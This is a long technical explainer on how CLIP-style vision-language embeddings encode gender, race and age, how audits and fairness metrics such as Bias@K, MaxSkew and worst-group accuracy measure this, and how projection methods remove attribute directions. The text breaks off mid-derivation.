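# Removing demographic attributes from vision-language embeddings and auditing what else disappears

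## How image-text embeddings come to carry gender, race and age

A vision-language embedding model converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Similar content gets similar embeddings, so a photograph of a dog on a beach has an embedding close to that of the sentence "a dog on a beach". The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Hundreds of similar models have followed. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists image search, content moderation, recommendation and image generation among their uses.

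The embedding of a photograph carries information about the people in it. Software can recover a person's apparent gender from the embedding almost without error, and race and approximate age less reliably, even when the application doesn't need this information. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove such a target attribute from embeddings and leave everything else in place. Nearly all of this work deals with perceived attributes rather than self-reported ones. Annotators or classifiers label people by how they look, usually with only two options for gender.

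### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that takes the pixels of a picture and a text encoder that takes a string of words. Each ends in a linear map to a vector of the same length (512 numbers in one common version), so pictures and texts share a single space.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained their image and text encoders on 400 million images from the web, using the text that accompanied each image instead of labels written by hand. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query.

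Training compares vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$,

$$\cos(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP first scales every vector to length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product $x\cdot t$.

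One training step takes a batch of $N$ = 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Only $N$ of the resulting $N^2$ combinations are real pairs. For each image, the training loss treats the choice of the right text as a multiple-choice question with 32,768 options:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(x_i,t_j)/\tau)}.$$

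The number $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply the loss separates the right answer from close wrong ones. A second, symmetric term measures how well the model matches each text to its image, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. Lowering this loss pulls real pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, hence the name contrastive training.

Operators use the same similarity for both retrieval and classification. For text-to-image retrieval, an operator embeds a photo collection once and stores the vectors. The system then embeds each user's query and ranks the photos by their cosine similarity to it. For zero-shot classification, the operator writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and assigns each image to the class whose sentence is most similar to it. The text embeddings serve as the classifier's weights,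 so the classifier needs no training of its own. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) explains that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses the CLIP embedding of the user's prompt to guide what it draws. An association in the text embedding can therefore end up in the picture.

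### Why the attributes end up in the vectors

The loss has no term for gender or race, but any feature that helps to pick the right caption out of 32,768 lowers it, and a person's appearance often helps. If a caption reads "woman playing tennis", an encoder that registers apparent gender can rule out every photograph that shows only men. Captions that name no group have a similar effect when an activity or occupation appears more often with one group than another.

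Web images show demographic groups in unequal numbers and doing different things. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to annotate 35,347 people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with captions. In the resulting annotations, named PHASE, 63.6% of the people were labelled as men, 35.1% as women, and 62.5% as White. Of the men, 26.9% were doing sports and 21% were posing, compared with 5.1% and 42.8% of the women.

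Two years later, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) published a much larger count in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They ran automatic classifiers over nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, an open dataset used to train several public versions of CLIP. The classifiers labeled about 42% of the detected people as men and 35% as women. They marked race as unclear for more than half. White was the largest racial category at roughly 28%, about four times the next largest, Black. Only 17% of the images with people showed both men and women. A web caption describes the whole image, so when everyone in it has the same apparent gender, a model can associate every word of the caption with that gender.

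The labels are imperfect, especially for race. On a sample of 648 images, the classifier and human annotators agreed about race at a kappa of 0.638 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), only slightly below the 0.654 between two humans. This suggests that the disagreement comes partly from ambiguity in the racial categories, as well as from the classifier's errors.

Girrbach and colleagues then checked how far these counts predict the behaviour of the models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the captions containing the word, kept those whose images showed only men or only women, and computed the share with women. On the model side they measured how much closer the word's text embedding $c$ lies to images of women, $F$, than to images of men, $M$:

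$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F(c)-\bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_F(c)$ and $\bar{s}_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the two sets of images, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities over both sets together.

A linear fit of the second quantity on the first explained between 57% and 71% of the variation, depending on which photographs supplied $F$ and $M$. So a good part of CLIP's gender lean fairly directly reflects who appeared next to which word. The remainder may come from indirect associations between words or from training itself. The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not White. The gender result is a correlation, since Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain CLIP on rebalanced data to see whether the lean would go away.

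### What it means for an attribute to lie along a direction

An embedding $x$ is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the dot product $x\cdot v$ is the point's coordinate along it. The direction $v$ encodes gender if images of women tend to have high coordinates and images of men low ones, so that a single cut-off sorts most of them correctly.

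A probe is a small classifier trained on finished embeddings to test whether they encode an attribute such as gender. A linear probe only finds a good direction in the embeddings and a cut-off along it. Radford and colleagues used a linear probe on FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age, and identified gender correctly in about 97.5% of cases. Accuracy was about 93% for race and 63% for age band. Zero-shot classification, which needs no probe, got gender right about 97% of the time, so the difference between the text embeddings for the two genders already gives a usable direction.

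The direction matters for search because a similarity score splits into two parts. If $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ are what remains of an image and a query once their components along $v$ are gone, then

$$x\cdot t=(x\cdot v)(t\cdot v)+x_\perp\cdot t_\perp.$$

The first term is the attribute's contribution. Suppose $v$ points from "man" to "woman", the query "a surgeon" has coordinate −0.1 along $v$, and two photographs, identical except that one shows a man and the other a woman, have coordinates −0.3 and +0.3. The man's photograph gains 0.03 and the woman's loses 0.03. The man's photograph therefore ranks first, although the query is neutral, meaning that it names no demographic group.

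Real queries lean toward one gender in this way. Chuang and colleagues compared the text embeddings of two hair-colour classes with those of prompts for "male" and "female". One class had a similarity of 0.83 to the male prompt and 0.78 to the female one; the other had 0.77 and 0.85. Subtracting the component along $v$ sets the first term to zero. This operation, called projection, came from earlier work on word embeddings and underlies most removal methods.

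Treating an attribute as a single direction is a simplification that fits some attributes better than others. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) traces gender bias across 42 professions to four attention heads, small components near the end of the image encoder. Switching them off reduced the bias overall and improved accuracy, but as bias fell for "doctor", it rose for "nurse". The same search for age gave weak and inconsistent effects, which suggests that the encoder spreads age over many components.

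CLIP's image and text embeddings also differ in their biases. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports that the image embeddings associate careers with men, while bias in the text embeddings typically concerns race and the association between gender and science. A direction found in the text embeddings may therefore miss some of the bias in the image embeddings.

### Disparities in what CLIP returns

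OpenAI published the first audit of CLIP, its own model. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) had the model classify 10,000 FairFace images. The labels were FairFace's seven race categories, each split into men and women, plus "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP put 4.9% of all the images into a non-human class, but 14.4% of the images of Black people. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women.

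The rates by race are less simple. The table shows them next to a figure from Girrbach and colleagues, who selected the LAION-400M images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words and measured how much larger or smaller each group's share was among those images than in the whole dataset.

| Group | CLIP chose a crime-related label (2021) | CLIP chose a non-human label (2021) | Change in share among crime-word captions (2025) |
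|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | +51% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | −22% |
| Indian / South Asian | 24.4% | 7.6% | +13% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | +19% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | +206% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | +20% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | −22% |

White faces drew crime labels most often in the audit, yet White people are under-represented beside crime words in the web data. The two columns concern different datasets, since OpenAI's model was not trained on LAION-400M, but the list of labels may explain more of the gap. An image receives a crime label only if none of the fourteen race-and-gender labels scores higher. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP chose the right race for only 58.3% of White faces, against 91.3% for the other groups together. Captions seldom mention that someone is White; Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work showing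 that people describe darker skin but tend to omit lighter skin. A label for White men may then score low even on images of White men, so that "criminal" outscores it more easily. This is conjecture, but it fits Wolfe and Caliskan's finding, reported in the *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), that CLIP places the concept "person", with no race specified, close to images of White people.

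Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the label list matters. When they added the label "child", the share of 10-to-19-year-olds placed in crime-related or non-human classes fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, even though the embeddings had not changed. An audit of this kind measures the model and the label list together, so its numbers do not carry over to another list.

Garcia and colleagues tested CLIP on ordinary retrieval, checking how often it ranked an image's own caption among the ten best matches out of 4,614. It did so for 63.1% of images of men and 59.1% of images of women. Age made a bigger difference, with 74.0% for babies and children and 55.9% for adults. They also annotated 100 Stable Diffusion pictures by hand. Prompts in neutral language produced 47.4% men and 35.5% women, and twice as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. The sample is small, and men outnumber women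 by no more than they do in the captioned photographs.

These findings describe models from 2021 and 2022. More recently, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models, including SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, on whether a celebrity in a photograph has blonde hair. Gender should be irrelevant to this task, but blonde hair is associated with women in web data. They scored each model by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, typically blonde men. On that measure, models trained on OpenAI's original data averaged 70.6%, while those trained on DFN-5B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 86.2%. The best model reached 89.2%.

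Newer models do better, but not because they are larger. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image encoder changed, the larger model did worse on the worst-performing group 16 times. Hair colour is a low-stakes test, and a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model handles crime words. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) finds that every multilingual model it covers associates crime with particular groups more strongly than its own English baseline does, in every language. One of these models, CAPIVARA, retrieved Portuguese captions better than the OpenCLIP model it was compared with, but its gender skew on crime words rose from 0.22 to 1.05.

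### Editing finished embeddings, for two different ends

Data quality predicts the worst-group scores better than model size does, which suggests training on better data, but few people can do that. Training the largest model in the original CLIP series took 592 graphics processors 18 days, and OpenAI's training data are proprietary. LAION-400M is open, but it is a list of web links, and the copy that Girrbach and colleagues gathered in 2022 held 90.7% of the original pairs. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two reasons, unavailable data and the expense of computation, for working on a model that already exists. Editing a model's output takes much less computation. Chuang and colleagues compute their correction with a formula, from a handful of prompts, and applying it takes one matrix multiplication per vector. An operator can also keep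 the original vectors and use the edited ones only where they suit the task.

What the edit should accomplish depends on which of two aims the operator has, and discussions of "debiasing" often run them together.

One aim of removing demographic attributes is fairer results. Berg and colleagues call a model unbiased if its similarity scores have the same distribution in every demographic group for queries that should have nothing to do with group, such as "a photo of a good person". They do not apply this standard to every query, since a search for 19th-century dockworkers may properly return mostly men. Someone has to decide which associations are legitimate, and they acknowledge that their method does not settle this.

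The other aim is to conceal an attribute from whoever holds the vectors. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. An attacker, perhaps a participating site that knows some of its own patients' histories, instead trains a probe to infer whether a patient has a chest tube, which the hospital did not mean to disclose. The target could also be gender or race. The measure of concealment is whether the attacker succeeds, regardless of search rankings.

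An edit can remove an attribute from a query's scores but leave it in the image embeddings. Chuang and colleagues change only the text embeddings. In the split formula above, this makes $t\cdot v$ zero for a neutral query, so the attribute term drops out of its scores. A probe can predict gender from the image embeddings as easily as before. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) accordingly tests classifiers that have already had a fairness correction against two kinds of attacker, one who sees only the predictions and one who reads the embeddings.

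Linear erasure, the usual way to conceal a demographic attribute, does not guarantee fair rankings. It changes the embeddings so that no linear predictor of the attribute can beat a constant guess. As He and colleagues note, this holds exactly when the groups have the same average embedding. After gender is erased, for example, every fixed text vector has the same average dot product with images of men and images of women. But users look at the top of a ranking, where two groups with equal average scores can still differ if one group's scores are more spread out. A nonlinear probe may also recover the attribute.

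Complete concealment would close both gaps, but it would also break explicit queries, which name a group on purpose. If image embeddings held no trace of gender, a search for "a woman firefighter" could not tell women from men.

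## Choosing the target and measuring the starting point

Before changing any vector, an operator has to decide which attribute to remove, whose judgement supplies the labels, which queries should ignore the attribute, and what result would count as fair. Researchers make these choices differently, often without much discussion, and the scores depend heavily on them.

### Which attribute, and whose labels

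Gender is the most common target, partly because face datasets with gender labels are more prevalent, as Berg and colleagues remark. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, say they would prefer the people in the photographs to describe themselves, but they had 32,000 existing images of strangers, so they hired trained annotators in six countries. Because a photograph cannot establish someone's gender, the annotators recorded "perceived gender presentation": more stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, outside the binary, or impossible to tell. *FACET* has no race labels; the paper argues that race is not a visually salient category and that misclassifying it causes distress. It records skin tone instead, on a ten-point scale that pools the answers of three annotators, and warns against using skin tone as a stand-in for race.

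In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) chose to label race instead of skin colour, noting that skin colour changes with the lighting and does not separate East Asian from White faces. Crowd workers sorted the faces into seven racial groups, with three workers judging each face. If at least two agreed, their answer stood. If all three differed, three more judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if the new workers did not agree either. They then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand every face where its prediction differed from the workers' label. An edit built on FairFace labels therefore removes race as crowd workers see it, while one built on FACET labels removes apparent skin tone, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

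People whose gender is hard for annotators to classify are often left out of the data. In FACET, the gender label is "unknown" for 11% of the people, and only 95 of about 50,000 are labeled non-binary. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) excludes both groups for consistency with earlier debiasing studies. Its scores therefore describe only people whom annotators could readily assign to one of two gender labels.

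Flickr30K and MS-COCO, two of the most common sources of test images, contain everyday photographs with five human-written captions each but no demographic labels. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, infer gender from the captions. An image counts as male if at least one caption contains a masculine word and none contains a feminine word, and the reverse rule applies to female images. Everything else counts as neutral, including photographs without people, mixed groups, and people whose gender no caption mentions. Wang and colleagues define gender as biological sex, but a caption records only what a stranger wrote about a picture. They acknowledge that missing gender words can corrupt the labels. The labels also depend on which words count as gendered. The list in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*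 has nine entries, including "lady" and "guy" but not "mother" or "father".

### Which queries should ignore the attribute

For face datasets, researchers usually write queries from a template such as "a photo of a smart person". Berg and colleagues filled theirs with pairs of adjectives, leaving out those tied to facial expression, such as "happy/sad", or to a demographic group, such as "beautiful/handsome". They kept "attractive/unattractive", which shows how much judgement goes into such a list.

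Wang and colleagues rewrote the captions of photographs to make them gender-neutral. "A man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet", "a little girl" became "a little child", and "a female surfboarder" became "a surfboarder". This yields thousands of queries, each with a known matching image. But a caption without gender words can still describe something associated with gender. Hardly anyone would call a search engine biased for returning mostly images of women for "a person in a wedding dress". Averaging a score over all rewritten captions treats this query the same as "a person is cooking".

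Queries that name a gender need a separate test. When a user asks for images of women, Wang and colleagues expect a good system to exclude images that show only men, so a gender-balanced result would be a mistake.

### What result would be fair

*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) and Wang and colleagues aim for equal numbers of men and women in the results of neutral queries such as "a person cooking". Others compare the results with the make-up of the collection. The two targets can differ widely. FACET contains about 33,000 people with a male presentation label and 10,000 with a female one, so 100 search results would show 50 men and 50 women under the first target, but about 77 men and 23 women if they mirrored the collection.

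*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a fairness system for recruiters' searches on LinkedIn and leaves open the desired share of each group. The shares could come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. In the paper's worked example, the baseline is the pool of qualified candidates, 40% men and 60% women. This baseline makes sense for hiring, where it is possible to say who qualifies. A search for "a smart person" has no qualified pool, so the only practical options are equal shares or the collection's shares.

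Classification allows another goal, equal accuracy. The model should recognise nurses in photographs equally often whether they are men or women. This goal requires a correct label for every image, so it cannot apply to a search for smart people. It also does not imply equal shares. If a larger proportion of women than men in a collection are nurses, a classifier that makes no mistakes will apply the label "nurse" to women more often.

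### Scores for search results

**Bias@K** compares the number of male and female images among the top $K$ results. For a query $c$ from a set $C$, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_K(c)=\frac{N_{\text{male}}-N_{\text{female}}}{N_{\text{male}}+N_{\text{female}}},\qquad \text{Bias@}K=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Delta_K(c),$$

and set $\Delta_K(c)$ to 0 if no result has a gender label. On 1,000 MS-COCO images CLIP had a Bias@10 of 0.2648. The male share of the gendered results is $(1+0.2648)/2$, or about 63%.

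The score keeps its sign, so opposite errors cancel. If "a person cooking" returns eight women and two men, and "a person repairing a car" returns eight men and two women, the scores are −0.6 and +0.6, which average to 0. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* averages the absolute values instead (AbsBias@K), which gives 0.6 for the same pair. But this average tends to be above zero even when there is no bias. Ten random draws from a large, evenly balanced collection have an expected AbsBias@10 of about 0.25, because they seldom split five and five.

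Bias also depends on $K$. CLIP's Bias on the same MS-COCO images was 0.09 for $K=1$, a third of its value for $K=10$. Part of this difference is probably arithmetic, because a neutral image adds a 0 to the average when it is the only result. When there are ten results, the fraction leaves out neutral images and counts only gendered ones. Wang and colleagues recommend $K=10$ because scores below $K=5$ vary more.

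**MaxSkew@K** finds the group with the largest excess over its intended share. If $r_{a,K}$ is the share of group $a$ among the top $K$ results and $q_a$ is the share it should have, then

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K=\max_{a}\,\ln\frac{r_{a,K}}{q_a}.$$

MaxSkew is 0 if every group has exactly its intended share of the top results, and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over queries. Chuang and colleagues use equal shares, so $q_a=0.5$ for two genders. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, they report a gender MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace of 0.206 before editing and 0.102 after. Since $0.5\times e^{0.206}\approx 0.61$ and $0.5\times e^{0.102}\approx 0.55$, halving the score reduced the larger gender's share of the top results from about 61% to about 55%.

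The conversion needs natural logarithms, and not every published figure uses them. In the LinkedIn example, men make up 20% of the top 100 results, half the intended 40%. The natural logarithm of one half is −0.69, but Geyik and colleagues report −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.

Opposite biases in different queries can cancel out in Bias@K, but not in MaxSkew. However, MaxSkew doesn't show whether men or women are over-represented. With more than two groups, it also describes only the most over-represented one. A race MaxSkew of 0.743, CLIP's starting value in Chuang and colleagues' test, means that one of seven racial groups makes up about 30% of the results. The other six could have nearly equal shares, or one of them could be almost absent. Geyik and colleagues use MaxSkew alongside MinSkew, the same logarithm for the most under-represented group.

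Scores for different attributes are also on different scales. With equal target shares, MaxSkew cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for two genders, but it can reach $\ln 7\approx 1.95$ for seven racial groups. Berg and colleagues measured 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race and concluded that the racial bias was more than twice as large. These scores correspond to a share of about 63% instead of 50% for the leading gender, and about 25% instead of 14% for the leading race. But the gender score is higher as a fraction of its maximum.

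A large $K$ can also hide an imbalance on the first page of results. Geyik and colleagues suggest $K=25$ for a search engine that shows 25 results per page. At that page size, 1,000 results fill 40 pages. If the first page shows only men, having 25 more women than men across the other 39 pages brings the gender MaxSkew@1000 back to 0. Geyik and colleagues also define NDKL, which compares the shares with the target at every cut-off in the ranking and gives the top positions more weight, but it cannot show which group benefits.

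**Skew@100** usually means the same logarithm with the collection's own shares as the target, computed on the top 100 results. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, take the largest value over the groups. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, take the largest absolute value:

$$\text{Skew@}100=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{a}\left|\ln\frac{r_{a,100}}{p_a}\right|,$$

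where $p_a$ is the group's share in the collection. Suppose a collection is 60% men and 40% women and the top 100 results are 70 men and 30 women. Jung and colleagues' formula gives $\ln(0.7/0.6)\approx 0.15$. With absolute values the women's shortfall counts for more, and the score is $|\ln(0.3/0.4)|\approx 0.29$. So the same ranking can have two Skew@100 scores, one nearly double the other. If a group disappears from the results altogether, the formula with absolute values has no finite value, and someone has to decide on a correction.

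Papers can use the same metric name but measure against different targets. *FairDeDup* (2024) measures MaxSkew@1000 against the dataset's shares, while Chuang and colleagues use equal shares. The difference matters little for gender on FairFace, which *Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) reports as 53% men and 47% women. A result with the same split as the dataset scores 0 against the dataset's shares and 0.06 against equal shares. On FACET, where the split is 77% to 23%, the scores are 0 and 0.43.

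### Scores for classification

The **demographic-parity gap** compares how often a classifier assigns each label to each group. For a set of classes $\mathcal{K}$, a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and two groups,

$$\Delta DP=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=k\mid a=1)-P(\hat{Y}=k\mid a=0)\bigr|.$$

If a model labels 8% of the women and 2% of the men in a collection as nurses, that class contributes a parity gap of 6 percentage points to the average. Jung and colleagues describe this measure as a gap in recall, but recall for nurses is the share of actual nurses that the model recognises. Gustafson and colleagues use recall on FACET, where CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 points more often if their presentation was female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often if it was male. A perfect classifier has no recall gap, but it can have a large parity gap if the occupations in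 the photographs differ by gender, and reducing that gap to zero would require wrong labels.

Zhao and colleagues report 11.60 for unedited CLIP, which is higher than the formula they print allows. Each group's prediction rates sum to 1, so the differences in the formula sum to at most 2 over all classes. With FACET's 52 classes, the average can be at most 2/52, or 3.8 percentage points. The reported number must come from a different calculation, possibly one based on recall. It can still be used to compare results within their tables, but not as the quantity in the formula.

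**Worst-group accuracy**, the score behind the blonde-hair comparison of 194 models, comes from research on spurious correlations, patterns that help a classifier on most examples and mislead it on the rest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form a group $g$ for each combination of label and attribute. The score, and the gap that researchers often report with it, are

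$$\text{WG}=\min_{g}\text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{gap}=\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}-\text{WG}.$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces grouped by hair colour and gender. It classified 94.8% of test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the group where it did worst. For zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, Chuang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%, a gap of 6.4 points.

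The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can mislead on its own, because it also shrinks when the average falls. If a model's average accuracy drops from 82% to 75% and its worst-group accuracy drops from 76% to 73%, the gap narrows from 6 points to 2 even though both accuracies are worse. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the group is small. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 180 blond men among the nearly 20,000 images in the CelebA test set. If they are the worst group and the model's accuracy on them is 75.9%, sampling error is about six points either way, so an improvement of two or three points may be chance.

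The average accuracy also needs a definition, because it depends on how the images are weighted. In Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the background doesn't match the bird's habitat in 5% of training images and half of test images. If a model relies on the background, an average weighted like the training set will be much higher than a plain average over the test set.

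### Scores for usefulness

In retrieval, **Recall@K** is the share of queries for which the matching image appears among the top $K$ results. It is unrelated to per-class recall. In Wang and colleagues' test on Flickr30K, CLIP ranked the matching photograph first for 67.2% of captions (Recall@1) and in the top ten for 93.6% (Recall@10). Recall@K depends heavily on the size of the collection. On MS-COCO, Recall@10 was 88.0% with 1,000 candidate images and 64.7% with 5,000.

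When recall is measured on neutral captions, only one image counts as correct for each caption. If "a man with a red helmet" is rewritten as "a person with a red helmet", a photograph of a woman in a red helmet fits just as well, but retrieving it still counts as an error. Recall can therefore fall without any loss that a user would notice. It can also stay high while the model loses the ability to answer queries that name a demographic attribute, because the neutral captions don't name one.

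The usual measure for zero-shot classification is accuracy, often on ImageNet. Few ImageNet classes involve people, so a stable score suggests that the embeddings still represent things like dogs and teapots well, but it is weak evidence that they preserve concepts closely related to gender.

### What each test set can measure

| Test set | Contents | Source of the labels | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
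| FairFace | 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from Flickr | Crowd workers, with rechecking | Skew by gender, race and age for queries such as "a smart person" |
| FACET | 32,000 images with 50,000 people in 52 occupations and activities | Trained annotators | Gaps in classification by gender presentation, skin tone and age |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces | The dataset's own yes/no attributes | Worst-group accuracy for hair colour and gender |
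| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water backgrounds | Known from the construction | Worst-group accuracy for bird type and background |
| Flickr30K | 31,783 photographs with five captions each | Gender words in captions | Skew and Recall@K for neutral captions |
| MS-COCO | Everyday photographs with five captions each; 5,000 in the usual test set | Gender words in captions | Bias@K and Recall@K for neutral captions |

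FairFace suits questions about association, but its images show only faces, so it cannot test whether a model recognises a female carpenter at work. Kärkkäinen and Joo collected photographs of real people for the dataset, so Berg and colleagues are wrong to describe the images as synthetic and to count that as a privacy advantage.

FACET is the better source for occupations, and it allows combinations such as skin tone with hair type. Its terms prohibit any use of the annotations for training, so an operator must find the attribute's direction with other data. Researchers usually use CelebA to test a single association. Waterbirds contains no demographic attribute, but its background labels are known, so it is useful for checking whether a method can remove an unwanted feature at all. Some of its bird labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning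 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

Flickr30K and MS-COCO come closest to ordinary image search, because their queries describe whole scenes. They are also where the gender labels are weakest.

### What to record before editing

An operator should run the unedited and edited embeddings through the same code, with the same images and queries, rather than take the starting value from another paper. On 1,000 Flickr30K images with neutral captions, Wang and colleagues measured CLIP's Recall@1 at 67.2%, while Zhao and colleagues measured it at 58.9%. *DeAR* (2023) reports that its settings for computing skew scores were inconsistent across models, and removing the inconsistency changed the baseline.

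A fairness baseline should record the score, the chosen target shares, the source of the labels, the list of queries and the value of $K$. The signed result for each query is also useful, because every average discussed above loses some of that information. The spread over repeated runs is useful too. In Zhao and colleagues' test, unedited CLIP had a Skew@100 of 0.172 with a standard deviation of 0.099, which makes small improvements hard to interpret. A random ranking of the same images shows how much skew chance alone produces.

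The baseline for usefulness should include at least Recall@K on the original and neutral captions, and zero-shot accuracy on the classes the application needs, both overall and for each group. If the aim is to conceal the attribute, the baseline should also include how well a probe predicts it from the unedited embeddings.

The operator also needs a list of concepts that must survive the edit. It includes explicit queries for the attribute and historical ones such as Berg and colleagues' 19th-century dockworkers. It also includes visible features that often accompany the attribute, such as beards, headscarves and hairstyles, which are easy to overlook. When gender is the target, race and age belong on the list too. Gustafson and colleagues had annotators label facial hair, headscarves, hair type and tattoos in FACET, so an operator can measure how well the model finds these before and after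 an edit. For concepts without labels, a few dozen hand-checked photographs each will reveal a collapse but not a small decline.

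## Removing directions described in words

Removing an attribute by projection requires knowing its direction. The easiest way to find the direction is from text, because the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" indicate the gender direction without anyone having to label photographs. The idea comes from research on word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector.

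### Gender as a direction between words

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. Subtracting such vectors solves analogies. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". This difference is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

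A single pair of words gives a poor estimate of the gender direction. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and every pair has associations of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including "she/he", "daughter/son" and "Mary/John". They centred each pair by subtracting its midpoint from both words, which removes what the words share and leaves half the difference between them, once with each sign. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the centred vectors, a far larger share than any single direction did in ten random vectors. They took it as the gender direction $g$.

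For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the component along $g$ and scaled the result back to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out 218 of these using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the vocabulary. Next, they made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical apart from gender, so that "babysit" became equally close to both.

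To measure the effect, they generated 150 word pairs analogous to "she/he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs before the edit and in 6% after it. "He is to doctor as she is to" produced "nurse" before the edit and "physician" after it. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points. However, the bias test is lenient because it generates pairs along the "she/he" difference, which is close to the direction the edit deletes.

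### From word pairs to prompts

*CLIP-Lite* (2021) presents an image-text model trained on far less data than CLIP, and applies the method to images. It replaces word pairs with sentence pairs such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl", finds the gender directions in their text embeddings, and subtracts them from image embeddings. Before the edit, sentences that mention men had an average score of 0.085 with their best-matching photographs of men and 0.057 with their best-matching photographs of women. Afterwards the averages were 0.069 and 0.067. Subtracting directions found in text can therefore remove much of the gender signal from image embeddings. But these queries explicitly mentioned men, and after the edit their scores barely distinguish photographs of men from photographs of women.

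Chuang and colleagues took the method to CLIP itself and edited the text embeddings. They write several prompts that describe the attribute and make their embeddings the columns of a matrix $A$. For hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the attribute to remove, there are six, three for men (using the words "male", "man" and "male celebrity") and three for women. They then multiply each text embedding $z$ by

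$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

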